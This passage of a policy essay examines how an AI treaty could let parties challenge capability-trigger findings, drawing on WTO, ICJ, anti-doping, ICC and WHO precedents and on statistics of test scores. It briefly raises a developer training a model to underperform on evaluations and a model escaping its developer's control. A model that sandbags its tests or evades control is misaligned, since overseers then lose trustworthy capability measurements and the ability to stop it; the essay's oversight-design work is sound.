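The Olympic rules let a panel make a temporary order, decide part of a case and send the rest to ordinary arbitration before the same arbitrators. An AI treaty could let a panel split a challenge in the same way, ruling on a temporary order in the first week and on the full case after a retest. The timetable for the model that passed 112 of 200 tasks might look like this.

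| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The authority makes the trigger finding and the halt begins. The laboratory hands over its logs and freezes a copy of the weights. |
| 2 | The developer lists the thirteen passes it disputes, in no more than 20 pages. |
| 3 | The authority answers pass by pass. |
| 4 | Three arbitrators, with technical assessors, hold a hearing by video. |
| 5 | The arbitrators rule on interim relief and decide what counts as a hint. |
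| 6–22 | A second laboratory tests the frozen model on the sealed set of 200 tasks. |
| 23 | Both sides receive the score, and either can ask to change the interim order. |
| 27 | The arbitrators hold the final hearing. |
| 30 | The arbitrators announce the full ruling. |
| 37 | The arbitrators issue their reasons, and their power to reopen the case ends. |

If a day of dangerous training does ten times as much harm as a day of needless halt, the arbitrators would lift the halt on day 5 only if they were more than about 91 per cent sure that the finding was wrong. If they lifted it with 60 days of the run left, 35 days would remain when the full ruling arrived, so the authority could still stop the run if it won. This is much of the reason for setting the limit at 30 days rather than 90.

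They should settle the meaning of "hint" at the same time, because the second laboratory needs to know what it may say to the model. Otherwise it might repeat the disputed method, and the parties would have the same argument about the new passes. Suppose the arbitrators strike out all thirteen, which leaves a first score of 99. If the treaty requires a combined score of 200 out of 400, the model has to pass at least 101 tasks in the retest for the finding to survive. The halt would end on day 30 if the model passed 94 tasks and continue if it passed 108.

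The retest is the step most likely to run late. The Stockholm laboratory took 44 days to report on Valieva's sample, and an AI test could involve much more work. If the second laboratory gives the model 300 attempts at each of 200 tasks, it has to run 60,000 attempts. If each attempt takes an hour, 500 copies of the model working in parallel would finish in five days. If each takes a full day, the laboratory would need more than 3,500 copies to finish in the 17 days allowed. The treaty could require the developer to lend the chips left idle by the halt for the retest, in machines that the authority has checked and locked.

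## How closely reviewers may re-examine the evidence

To rule within 30 days on the model with 112 passes, a panel must know how much of the laboratory's work it may redo, which depends on the standard of review. When reviewers decide afresh, they work out the right score themselves and substitute it for the laboratory's. When they check only for reasonableness, they uphold any score a competent laboratory could have reached, even if they would have reached a different one.

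The standard of review often matters more than who sits on the panel, though negotiators may be tempted to argue mostly about the panel. Suppose the three arbitrators are AI engineers who think hints spoiled all thirteen disputed passes, but who know that some respected evaluators allow such hints. Their ruling depends on which question the treaty requires them to answer.

| Question for the arbitrators | Ruling |
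|---|---|
| What is the correct score? | The score falls to 99 and the halt ends |
| Did the laboratory have coherent reasons and respectable evidence for counting the passes? | 112 stands if the laboratory explained why it allows such hints |
| Did the laboratory follow its own protocol? | 112 stands unless the protocol forbade hints |

Diplomats would have to rule the same way as engineers if they considered only whether the decision was reasonable and took honest technical advice. A hostile panel might rule differently, because it could call almost any decision unreasonable. A treaty should therefore set out the steps of the review and not rely on the word "reasonable" alone.

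### Two rulings on beef

The WTO's judges developed their steps for reviewing evidence in a long dispute over beef. The European Communities, as the EU was then known at the WTO, banned meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones, and the United States and Canada complained. Article 5.1 of the WTO agreement on food safety requires governments to base such bans on a risk assessment, so the judges had to decide whether the Europeans had done so.

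The Europeans asked for a deferential reasonableness test in complicated scientific cases. The Appellate Body refused, but it also thought panels "poorly suited" to decide the science afresh. It asked whether the risk assessment reasonably supported the ban, and the Europeans lost in January 1998 (Jean Monnet Program, 2025). Their studies showed a general risk of cancer from the hormones but did not examine the residues left in meat. An AI authority could lose in the same way if it inferred from a high score on general biology questions that a model could help someone make a weapon.

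The Europeans then paid for 17 new studies. In 2003 they adopted a permanent ban for one hormone, oestradiol-17β, and a provisional ban for the other five. The United States and Canada kept up their trade retaliation, and the Europeans brought a case of their own. The panel consulted six scientists, compared their opinions and decided that the evidence did not support the permanent ban.

In October 2008 the WTO Appellate Body reversed that decision because the panel had in effect chosen the science it thought best. The panel should have asked whether the risk assessment rested on "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence". To answer that, a panel identifies the science behind the ban and checks that it comes from a qualified and respected source, though it may be a minority view. The panel then checks that the government's conclusions follow from the evidence and are strong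 enough to justify the ban.

Even so, eleven years after the first panel report, the Appellate Body did not decide whether the ban was lawful, because it considered the panel's analysis too flawed and the facts too contested. An AI treaty cannot leave the lawfulness of a halt undecided, which is another reason to let appeal judges remand cases with a deadline.

The 2008 test fits AI evaluation in one respect. One of the scientists, Dr Cogliano, told the panel that the two sides disagreed about whether there was a safe dose because they started from different assumptions, neither of which had been proved. AI laboratories can disagree in the same way about how many attempts a model should get. Under the 2008 test, an authority could count a task that the model solved once in 300 attempts, as long as respected evaluators did the same and it explained its choice.

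The WTO's reason for deference applies less well to an AI treaty. WTO members may decide how much risk their own people should run, so a deferential panel leaves a government free to protect its own public. Under an AI treaty, a deferential panel would leave an international authority free to stop a company in someone else's country. The states would already have chosen the acceptable risk when they wrote the trigger, so the authority could ask for deference only to its technical skill. As with the anti-doping presumption, a new laboratory would first have to demonstrate that skill.

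### Reasonable for its stated aims

In 2010 Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice over JARPA II, a Japanese programme that killed whales in the Antarctic. The international whaling convention lets governments license whaling "for purposes of scientific research", and the court had to decide whether JARPA II qualified.

According to *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice's summary of its judgment, Japan's own opinion could not settle the matter. The judges asked whether the programme involved scientific research, and then whether its design and use of lethal methods were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. They declined to define science or to judge whether the objectives were worthwhile.

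Japan lost by 12 votes to 4, and the court ordered it to revoke the permits. The judges accepted that the programme was broadly scientific and that killing whales was not unreasonable in itself. But Japan had planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks each season. It killed no humpbacks, only 18 fin whales in seven seasons, and only 103 minke whales in 2012–13, yet it never revised its targets. The judges found no evidence that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing. Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales but could point to only two peer-reviewed papers.

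Cannizzaro (2016), in *Proportionality and Margin of Appreciation in the Whaling Case*, finds two levels of review in the judgment, a looser one for whether the programme was research and a stricter one for whether the killing served the research. Reviewers of a trigger finding could likewise give the laboratory latitude in its choice of method but check closely whether it followed that method.

Suppose the protocol allowed 10 attempts at each task, but the logs show 300 attempts at each of the thirteen disputed tasks and 10 at each of the others. The arbitrators can ask why the laboratory treated those tasks differently, and disregard the passes on them if it has no good answer, without deciding whether 300 attempts make a better test. This approach would not catch a laboratory that faithfully followed a bad protocol.

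### Who advises the reviewers

Most arbitrators will need scientists to explain the evidence, and the hormone case shows the risk in choosing them. Two of the panel's six scientists, Boisseau and Boobis, had worked on the international hormone assessments that the European Communities were challenging. The Appellate Body did not doubt their expertise, but it held that consulting them had compromised the panel's independence. According to the WTO (2008), the European Communities took this to mean that when a government challenges an international assessment, the panel should not take advice from the people who produced it.

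For AI, that would exclude anyone who had helped to write the testing protocol or choose the tasks, as well as the staff of the laboratory that ran the test, and few people might remain. The hormone panel identified only six available experts with extensive experience in risk analysis, and at least one party objected to each of them. The parties to an AI treaty should therefore agree on a list of assessors before the first case and limit how many names each side can strike out.

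The International Court of Justice can appoint its own experts, but in the whaling case it relied on those called by the parties. *The ICJ Whaling Case*, a law journal article, argues that the court should have used this power to take direct scientific evidence on what counts as research. The parties' experts were still useful, particularly where they agreed. Both sides' experts said that Japan's method for setting the number of minke whales to catch lacked transparency, and the judges relied on that.

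An AI panel could hear each side's experts and appoint its own assessors for the points on which they disagree. Under a deferential standard, it would have to ask the assessors whether a respected evaluator would score the task as a pass and whether the laboratory explained why it did. If it asked whether they would have passed the task themselves, they would be redoing the test instead of reviewing the laboratory's scoring.

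### Whether 112 out of 200 is enough

Reviewers also need a *standard of proof*, the degree of certainty a party must reach, and a *burden of proof*, which determines who loses if the evidence falls short. The invented case is close enough that either rule could determine the outcome.

If all 112 passes are genuine and the 200 tasks are a random sample from a large pool, the range worked out for retests, 98 to 126 passes, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 49 to 63 per cent around the pass rate of 56 per cent. The interval includes 50 per cent, so the developer can say the test has not shown that the trigger is met.

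The authority can answer with a p-value, here the chance that a model able to pass exactly half the pool would score 112 or more by luck. Such a model would score 100 on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. A score of 112 is 1.7 standard deviations higher, which gives a p-value of about 0.045 under a normal approximation. Many scientists treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant, so the finding stands.

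The developer can reply with a two-sided test, which also counts scores as far below 100 as 112 is above it. That doubles the p-value to about 0.09, which is too high to support the finding. The one-sided test fits better, since the states want to know only whether the model has reached the trigger. But 0.045 comes from a bell-curve approximation. An exact calculation gives 0.052, which is why the decision limit suggested earlier was 113 passes, not 112. The treaty should name the test and the method of calculation in advance, because otherwise each side will be able to present the arbitrators with a correctly calculated p-value that supports its case.

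To estimate *q*, the chance that the finding is wrong in the formula for interim relief, reviewers have to combine the score with what they already believed, because none of these figures measures that chance. If they had no view about the model, 112 passes would leave about a 4 per cent chance that its real pass rate was below half. If earlier tests had led them to expect about 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the chance would be about 20 per cent. The authority would win either way on the balance of probabilities, which requires only that its case be more likely than not, but in the second situation it would lose if the treaty required 90 per cent certainty.

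The confidence interval matters only if the trigger is half of the wider pool of tasks. If the trigger is half of these particular 200 tasks, there is no sampling error, and 112 is more than 100. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a similar distinction, according to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov. It separates benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its estimated performance on a broader population of similar questions.

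The guide's statistical models also estimate how hard each question is. Arbitrators could use such estimates to see whether the thirteen disputed passes came on tasks much harder than the others the AI model solved, which would support the claim that it had help.

Results this close to a threshold occur in practice. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) tested 14 models on three concepts, measuring how clearly each model's internal activity separated contrasting prompts. Each of the 42 results was based on only 16 pairs of prompts, and for 26 of them the 95 per cent interval included the pass mark.

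### When the trigger has to be ruled out

Some states will not want to wait for proof and could adopt a precautionary rule, under which the halt applies unless the test shows that the model is below the trigger. With the same one-in-twenty allowance for error, a developer would need 87 passes or fewer to show this, while an authority that had to prove the model met the trigger would need 113 or more. A score from 88 to 112 would prove neither, so whoever bears the burden of proof would lose.

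The table gives the chance of a halt after one test of 200 tasks.

| Share of the whole pool the model can pass | Authority must prove the trigger met (113 or more) | Simple count (100 or more) | Developer must rule the trigger out (88 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | under 1% | under 1% | 14% |
| 44% | under 1% | 5% | 53% |
| 50% | 4% | 53% | 96% |
| 56% | 47% | 96% | over 99% |
| 62% | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |

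Under the precautionary rule, the halt continues even if the arbitrators strike out all thirteen disputed passes, because the score of 99 is still far above 87. Under a simple count, striking them out would end the halt.

The burden also affects who wants more testing. On a 200-task test, the developer could rule the trigger out only if its model passed no more than 87 tasks, or 43.5 per cent. On an 800-task test, the limit would rise to 376 tasks, or 47 per cent. A developer that bore the burden would therefore have a reason to pay for longer tests, but it would also have a stronger reason to train its model to underperform. A test result is a lower bound on ability, so 87 passes rule the trigger out only if the testers tried hard enough. The treaty would have to specify the tools, the number of attempts and the extra training they must use.

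Developers already apply rules of this kind to themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft and against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed them. Its policy requires them unless it has determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold, and it said it might remove them if later tests cleared the model. Anthropic later said it had no longer been able to confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop such weapons.

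In February 2026 OpenAI treated a coding model as highly capable in cybersecurity without "definitive evidence", according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex system card*. In a more serious case that August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. A critical model can find unknown flaws in secure systems or attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, after more tests, the company concluded on 1 September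 that the model met the critical threshold.

In the Astra case the precaution proved justified within four weeks, though one case cannot show how often such decisions are unnecessary. The companies also had less at stake than a developer under a treaty would. They mostly added safeguards and did not halt training, they could reverse their decisions themselves, and they did not have to convince outsiders. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that an internal group approves the threat models behind OpenAI's thresholds, with no independent validation.

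A precautionary rule combined with deferential review would be very hard on developers. The arbitrators would ask only whether the authority had coherent reasons for saying it could not rule the trigger out, and it would nearly always have them. The hormone rulings contain two limits that an AI treaty could borrow. Theoretical uncertainty alone does not count as a risk, so the authority would need some evidence about the particular model. Under Article 5.7 of the food safety agreement, a government may act provisionally when the evidence is insufficient, but it has to use the information available, look for more, and review the measure within a reasonable time.

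Under the 30-day timetable, the authority could rely on precaution until the retest. After that it should have to show that the trigger is met, because it has had its chance to look for more evidence. The outcome can still depend on the standard of proof. If the arbitrators strike out the thirteen passes and the model passes 108 of the sealed tasks, the combined score is 207 out of 400. That is enough on a simple count, which is roughly the balance of probabilities, but the authority would need 217 if the treaty requires a p-value below 0.05.

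### Evidence the developer may not see

Reviewers cannot re-examine evidence that a laboratory or government withholds, and a dispute over dangerous capabilities will involve several kinds of secret. The most common are the test tasks, because a task that checks whether a model can help make a weapon may teach someone how to make one. But when the dispute is about a hint that a tester gave the model, reviewers usually need to see what the tester wrote rather than the chemistry, so the laboratory could black out the technical content and hand over the rest.

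Where the content does matter, specialists with government security clearance could read it and advise the arbitrators in a session closed to the public and sometimes to one of the parties. The rest of the case could stay open. In the 2008 hormone appeal, the judges let the public watch the hearing on closed-circuit television but did not show other governments that wanted their statements kept confidential. Brazil, China, India and Mexico had objected to opening the hearing at all. WTO rules also require a government that submits confidential information to provide a publishable summary if another member asks for one.

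The developer's secret weights can stay on the two-key machine suggested for retests. In 2025, Anthropic described a further safeguard, a limit on how fast data can leave the system. A model's weights are so large that this limit would probably allow a thief to be caught before copying them all. The developer's training data and testing methods are harder to protect because an assessor who works for a competitor could remember them, which is another reason to exclude assessors with ties to a competitor.

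Intelligence is the hardest kind of secret to handle. A government may know from an intercepted message that a developer is hiding a more capable version of its model, but it will not tell an opponent how it knows. An assessor cleared by Washington could not expect to read Chinese intelligence, and vice versa. The treaty could avoid much of this problem by letting intelligence justify a test or an inspection but never a trigger finding, so that a halt would rest on scores both sides can examine. If the developer refused the test, the arbitrators could count the refusal against it without seeing the intelligence.

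In a closed session, the excluded party cannot correct mistakes that only it would notice. Suppose the developer suspects that the model remembered the answers to some disputed tasks instead of working them out, because the tasks closely resemble examples in its training data. The developer cannot check this because it has not seen the tasks, and the assessors cannot because they have not seen the training data. In some national-security cases, British courts use special advocates, who are cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue for the excluded person but generally cannot discuss it with that person afterwards. An advocate in the AI case could not describe the tasks to the developer's engineers and so would not learn about the resemblance. Assessors could find it by searching the training data themselves on the developer's premises, and the treaty should give them the right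 to do so.

A treaty could also let a few of the developer's engineers obtain clearance, but whoever grants the clearance could turn down the best witness. Giving the developer a summary of undisclosed evidence helps, and judges can give that evidence less weight, as the EU's court did in Kadi's case. Arbitrators should also review such evidence more closely, because if the developer cannot test it and they defer to the laboratory, nobody outside the authority has checked it. If the authority withholds the logs of the thirteen disputed passes from the developer, the arbitrators should decide those passes afresh, whatever standard they apply to the other 99.

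## Challenging a finding that a trigger was not met

A laboratory can also miss a dangerous ability. The developer of the model that passed only 95 of the 200 tasks has no reason to contest the negative finding. Anyone who suspects the model can do more needs a way to reopen it. Most appeal systems don't offer one, because their designers wanted to protect the restricted party.

### What a missed trigger costs

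A developer will report a needless halt on the first day, but a missed trigger may go unnoticed until a criminal uses the dangerous ability or the model escapes its developer's control. If a day of dangerous training does ten times as much harm as a day of needlessly halted training, a missed trigger is also worse than a needless halt of the same length.

One-sided appeals make this error more common. Suppose the authority adds the scores of two tests and orders a halt at 200 passes out of 400, but only the developer can ask for the second test. The developer can then retest after an unlucky first score and stop after a lucky one. The table compares this with a rule that lets either side ask, assuming that both laboratories use the same method and that whoever dislikes the first score always asks for a retest.

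| Share of the whole pool the model can pass | Halted if only the developer can ask | Halted if either side can ask |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 4% | 6% |
| 48% | 16% | 23% |
| 52% | 67% | 80% |
| 56% | 96% | 99% |

The two-sided rule catches 13 more of every hundred models that can pass 52 per cent of the pool, but it also needlessly halts seven more of every hundred that can pass 48 per cent. States that consider a missed trigger the more serious error should accept that trade-off.

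If only trigger findings can be appealed, the authority's staff risk a lawsuit and a reversal every time they order a halt, but face neither risk when they find that a trigger was not met. Officials would have an incentive to find that a borderline score did not meet the trigger.

### Who would object

A rival government might suspect that the laboratory tested the model too leniently, and a developer halted at 112 would want to know why its competitor was still training. States with no AI companies would be exposed to the danger but receive none of the profits. Scientists inside the agency, who know the test logs best, may have argued for a trigger finding and lost. Civil society groups and independent evaluators may discover the ability later, in a related model or after release.

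Few challengers would have standing to contest a finding that a trigger was not met. Courts usually require a challenger to show that a decision affects them in particular, and a missed trigger spreads a small risk over everybody. Most treaties let only states bring complaints, and employees can rarely take their own agency to court over a scientific judgment. Outsiders also lack the logs, so they can't easily show what the laboratory missed.

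### A watchdog that can appeal

Anti-doping law gives the clearest right to contest a clearance. Under WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code 2021* (2021), WADA can appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport when a tribunal clears an athlete, or when a national agency decides not to bring a charge after a positive test. The sport's international federation and the athlete's national agency can also appeal, as can the International Olympic Committee if the decision affects the Games. Rival athletes cannot, and Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 13*, which sets out New Zealand's version of the 2027 rules, explicitly excludes athletes who might benefit from a competitor's disqualification. This keeps out the people with most reason to harass the accused, but leaves those rivals dependent on WADA to appeal.

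WADA can wait to see whether anyone else appeals, because its deadline falls at least 21 days after everyone else's. If a national body misses a reasonable deadline that WADA has set for a decision, WADA can go straight to CAS as if that body had cleared the athlete. Without this rule, an agency could protect an athlete by never deciding. Under the 2021 code, the national body pays WADA's legal costs only if CAS finds a violation and considers that WADA acted reasonably. The New Zealand text for 2027 drops the first condition, so the body may have to pay even if CAS finds no violation. An AI treaty needs a similar rule against delay, since a laboratory that withholds a result for six months has in effect let training continue.

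The sprinter Erriyon Knighton would have kept his clearance if WADA and World Athletics had not had the right to appeal. The US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) accepted the explanation that he had eaten contaminated meat and did not appeal, as 张 reported, but the other two bodies did. His provisional suspension ended on 19 June 2024 and his ban began nearly fifteen months later, on 12 September 2025, according to CAS (2025). A developer cleared by mistake could finish several training runs in that time.

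### Twenty-three swimmers

A right of appeal also does little if its holder decides not to use it. In early January 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive at a national competition in Shijiazhuang for trimetazidine, the heart drug later found in Kamila Valieva's sample. The concentrations were low, at most 1.7 billionths of a gram per millilitre of urine. Nearly all the competitors had stayed at the same hotel. Investigators took 910 samples there and found traces of the drug on carts that had held seasoning containers, in a kitchen drain and in a ventilation hood. They never found out how it got there. On 15 June 2021, China's anti-doping agency, CHINADA, concluded that the swimmers had unknowingly eaten contaminated food, and it charged nobody.

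WADA had until 4 August to appeal. *Investigation Report* (Cottier, 2024) reconstructs what happened from WADA's emails. An outside law firm advised on 8 July that an appeal would probably fail. Olivier Rabin, WADA's senior science director, estimated that the swimmers must have swallowed "a few micrograms", which struck him as a lot for contamination. He was also surprised that nobody on the hotel staff was taking the drug. But he could not rule out contamination, so he accepted that explanation. His colleague Irene Mazzoni also found it hard to believe, but agreed to close the case.

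The swimming federation, then called FINA, had a separate right of appeal. It filed a confidential appeal in mid-July to avoid missing the deadline and withdrew it a week later. Its executive director told Cottier that, as far as he knew, the federation had never appealed against a national agency's decision unless WADA did too. In practice, then, the federation's right of appeal did not operate independently of WADA's. Several of the swimmers went to the Tokyo Olympics that summer, and some won medals.

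The press reported the cases in April 2024. WADA then hired Eric Cottier, a Swiss former prosecutor, to assess whether it had favoured China and whether its decision not to appeal was reasonable. He found no sign of favouritism and thought the decision reasonable. He said that an appeal usually takes 6 to 18 months, and that bringing one against 23 people who had never had a hearing would probably have been disproportionate. But he criticised WADA for keeping no proper file, not documenting why it had not appealed, and telling nobody that the case was closed.

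Cottier also considered retesting the samples, which were still in the Beijing laboratory, but decided against it because nobody had alleged tampering or laboratory error. Another test could have confirmed that the drug was there, but could not have shown how the swimmers had ingested it.

*Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart on WADA's Full Cottier Report* called for a new investigation, with neutral third parties choosing both the investigator and the scope. The American agency also complained that Cottier had taken facts from CHINADA without checking them. Its point about scope is a good one. Cottier expressly declined to judge whether CHINADA was right because that was a matter for CAS, which never heard the case.

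WADA's general counsel, Ross Wenzel, defended the decision in Swimming World's *WADA-Appointed Independent Prosecutor Exonerates WADA in Chinese Doping Case*. He argued that WADA would have had to persuade CAS that contamination was not the more probable explanation, and that the evidence did not allow that. Wenzel had reviewed the file in 2021 as an outside lawyer, so he was defending his own advice. He may still be right. Many swimmers from different clubs had similar traces, and the drug was found in a hotel kitchen, which is stronger evidence of contamination than Knighton's oxtail. But anti-doping rules normally require athletes to show where the drug came from, and Cottier notes that the swimmers never had to.

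If a party with the right to appeal a negative finding decides not to, an AI treaty should require it to send written reasons to everyone else who could appeal, before their deadlines expire. Under such a rule, FINA would have received Rabin's doubts in writing while it could still appeal.

### Judges who could only ask

The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences, gives some outsiders a weaker remedy. A member state can refer a situation to the prosecutor. If the prosecutor decides not to investigate, Article 53 of the court's founding treaty lets that state ask the judges to review the decision, and the judges can ask the prosecutor to reconsider. The UN Security Council has the same right over situations it refers. Victims can send in their views but can't start a review.

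In May 2013 Comoros asked the International Criminal Court to investigate Israel's 2010 raid on ships carrying aid to Gaza. Ten people had died as a result of the raid on one of the ships, the Mavi Marmara, which was registered in Comoros. The prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, found a reasonable basis to believe that Israeli soldiers had committed war crimes. But in November 2014 she declined to investigate because she thought the case was not grave enough for the court.

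In July 2015 the judges found errors in the prosecutor's assessment, by two votes to one, and asked her to reconsider. She confirmed her decision in November 2017. A year later the judges held that she had not properly reconsidered it. The appeals judges agreed in September 2019, but held that while she had to accept the judges' reading of the law, the final decision remained hers. That December she declined for the third time to open an investigation. In September 2020 the judges rejected Comoros's last request. They still saw errors in her reasoning, but thought it unclear how far they could go in asking her to correct them.

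Comoros got its arguments heard, which a small state could not have expected from a political council, but it did not get an investigation in more than seven years. A prosecutor has some excuse for being free to decline cases, since she can't pursue every crime in the world. An AI authority would not need that freedom, because the states would want a halt whenever a model reached the trigger.

The treaty contains a stronger rule that suits AI better. If the prosecutor declines to investigate only because an investigation would not serve "the interests of justice", the judges can review that decision on their own initiative, and it takes effect only if they confirm it. An AI treaty could likewise require confirmation whenever the authority accepts that a model scored above the trigger but declines to make a finding for some other reason, such as an upcoming summit.

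### Seven days in January 2020

In January 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) decided not to declare an emergency over the new coronavirus in China, then reversed that decision a week later without an appeal. Its Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after hearing a committee of outside experts. The committee met on 22 and 23 January and split almost evenly, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare an emergency. The committee offered to meet again in about ten days, or sooner if he wished.

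On 23 January China had fewer than 600 confirmed cases, and Tedros said there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people in other countries. By 30 January China had more than 7,700, and the virus was spreading between people in several other countries. The committee changed its advice and Tedros declared the emergency that day.

The experts had said they would look again, and the facts they were watching had changed, so nobody had to show that the first decision was wrong. This is probably the easiest kind of reversal for an institution to accept.

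It worked partly because the virus produced the new evidence in public, whereas a model in a locked data centre produces none unless someone tests it. The Director-General also decided whether to reconvene. The health regulations let a country where an outbreak has occurred propose ending an emergency, but they give no country the right to demand that one be declared, so even here the formal right belongs to the side under restriction.

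### Developers who clear themselves

AI developers today usually make negative findings about their own models. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers help with known weapons. When it released Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the higher one, CB-2, as "functionally replacing rare expert talent", the limiting factor in developing new weapons. The company released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

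*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a test in which expert teams used the model on two research scenarios, one of which involved viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have done the task in 16 hours without the model. But no team's plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate how new its ideas were.

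Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with the judgment but doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. He also wants to know what higher number would have changed the judgment. A government contesting such a finding would have the same difficulty, since it could dispute any of these figures without knowing whether a different number would change the finding.

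Anthropic has been fairly open about how close these calls are. In June it described its negative finding on Mythos 5 as a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and it attached "some uncertainty" to its finding on Mythos 5.1. In September it cleared Opus 5.5 partly because the model had not improved on several weaknesses Anthropic had considered "disqualifying" in Mythos 5.1, according to its *System Card* (2026). Anthropic can also change the threshold. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among its policy changes.

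An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the model but criticised how the company reached it. Anthropic's judgment may have rested on fewer than ten experts, with only three on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate what it can do. They were most concerned that Anthropic had not asked anyone outside the company to check the finding, although it had done so for other risks.

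Mowshowitz does dispute another of Anthropic's negative findings on Mythos 5.2, about how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR had just estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3. When Anthropic cleared Opus 5.5 on the same question, it noted that its measures did not show a sustained doubling. METR's central estimate is just short of a doubling, and its range extends above one. Mowshowitz can argue in public that the finding is wrong, but neither he nor METR can require another test.

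A wrong negative finding would do less harm if protections did not all depend on one threshold. *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic added protections against novel weapons to its Mythos 5 generation although it judged that the model fell short of CB-2. The essay proposes formal warning levels between the two thresholds. In January 2020, WHO's committee complained that it could only advise for or against an emergency, and it also suggested an intermediate level of alert.

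### Three remedies for a score of 95

| Remedy | Closest example | What happens to the model that scored 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | International Criminal Court | The authority looks again and may repeat its finding |
| Compulsory retest | None of these cases | Another laboratory tests the frozen model, and the new result decides |
| Substituted finding | CAS in the Knighton case | The reviewers declare the trigger met on the existing evidence |

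Reconsideration alone is too weak, as Comoros found. Letting reviewers substitute their own finding works when the dispute is about which solutions count. If the laboratory refused to count five tasks that the model solved after many attempts, and the reviewers decide that such solutions count, the score becomes 100 and they can find that the trigger was met. But if the complaint is that the testers did not try hard enough, the missing passes are not in the logs, and only a retest can reveal them. The second laboratory should therefore have to use stronger methods than the first.

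### Rivals, retests and leaks

A rival government would have good reason to challenge every negative finding if each challenge stopped training. Training should therefore continue unless a reviewer orders an interim halt. The earlier formula for interim relief applies in reverse. If *p* is the chance that the model has really reached the trigger, a halt is justified when *p* is greater than *c* / (*h* + *c*). If *h* is ten times *c*, the threshold is only about 9 per cent.

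For a reviewer with no earlier view of the model, a score of 95 out of 200 leaves about a 24 per cent chance that the model can pass at least half of the whole pool. Any score from 91 to 99 leaves more than a 9 per cent chance. States that accept the ten-to-one ratio should therefore order a retest for every score in that range, without waiting for a challenger, and pause training until the result. States that find this excessive must think the danger is lower than the ratio implies.

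Repeated retesting can wrongly trigger a halt. A model that can pass 44 per cent of the pool has about a 5 per cent chance of reaching 100 on one test. If rivals could demand a new test every month and any single success counted, the model would have a 46 per cent chance of being halted within a year. Adding the scores of all tests that use the same method removes this problem. A challenger should have to name a better method to start a new count.

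Leaks are harder to prevent if challengers can see the file, and a rival could learn from the logs how capable the model is and how to draw the ability out. A challenger could instead submit evidence without receiving any, and learn only the final score and whether the finding changed. The authority should still publish the existence of every negative finding. The 2021 anti-doping code allows a decision that clears an athlete after a hearing to be published only with the athlete's consent, which protects people who did nothing wrong. But the swimmers' case shows the harm done when the public learns of a clearance three years later.

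### Who gets through the door

Requiring new evidence is a better way for a treaty to filter challenges than requiring a minimum number of states to back them. A minimum would stop a single hostile government from bringing a challenge alone, but a bloc could easily supply the signatures, and a lone state with a damning transcript would be shut out. A developer's email about a hidden version of the model would qualify as new evidence, as would a method that makes a related model pass tasks it used to fail, but a complaint that the laboratory was too lenient would not.

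Somebody has to judge whether the evidence is good enough, and a scientific panel could do that faster than a council. Under Article 90 of the EU's AI Act, a panel of independent experts can already send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for the law's stricter category. The alert has to give reasons, and the Commission can then investigate but does not have to.

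An AI treaty should go further and require a retest whenever the panel issues an alert. Any state, civil society group or agency scientist could bring new evidence to the panel without having to prove standing. If the panel turned them down, it would have to say why in writing. The agency's scientists would also need protection from dismissal, or the best-informed challengers would stay silent.

Because a model in training keeps changing, a negative finding should also expire, perhaps after a fixed amount of further training compute. The developer would then have to submit the model for retesting even if nobody had challenged the first result.

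## What developers can do in domestic courts and investment arbitration

If an AI treaty lets only states contest a finding, a developer whose training run is stopped will not be a party to the case. It can still sue its government. An international agency has no police, so a government has to issue an order to enforce the finding, and companies regularly challenge government orders in court. A domestic court might cancel the order. A foreign-owned developer may also be able to claim damages before an arbitration tribunal.

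### Why not sue the agency

International organisations are usually immune from suit in national courts. States grant this immunity in the founding treaty or in an agreement with the host country, so that one member's judges cannot control a body that belongs to all of them. A 1946 convention protects the United Nations from all legal process unless it waives its immunity. Dutch courts refused to hear a claim against the UN by relatives of people killed at Srebrenica in 1995, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted that refusal in 2013. American courts also dismissed a claim by Haitians over the cholera that UN peacekeepers brought to Haiti.

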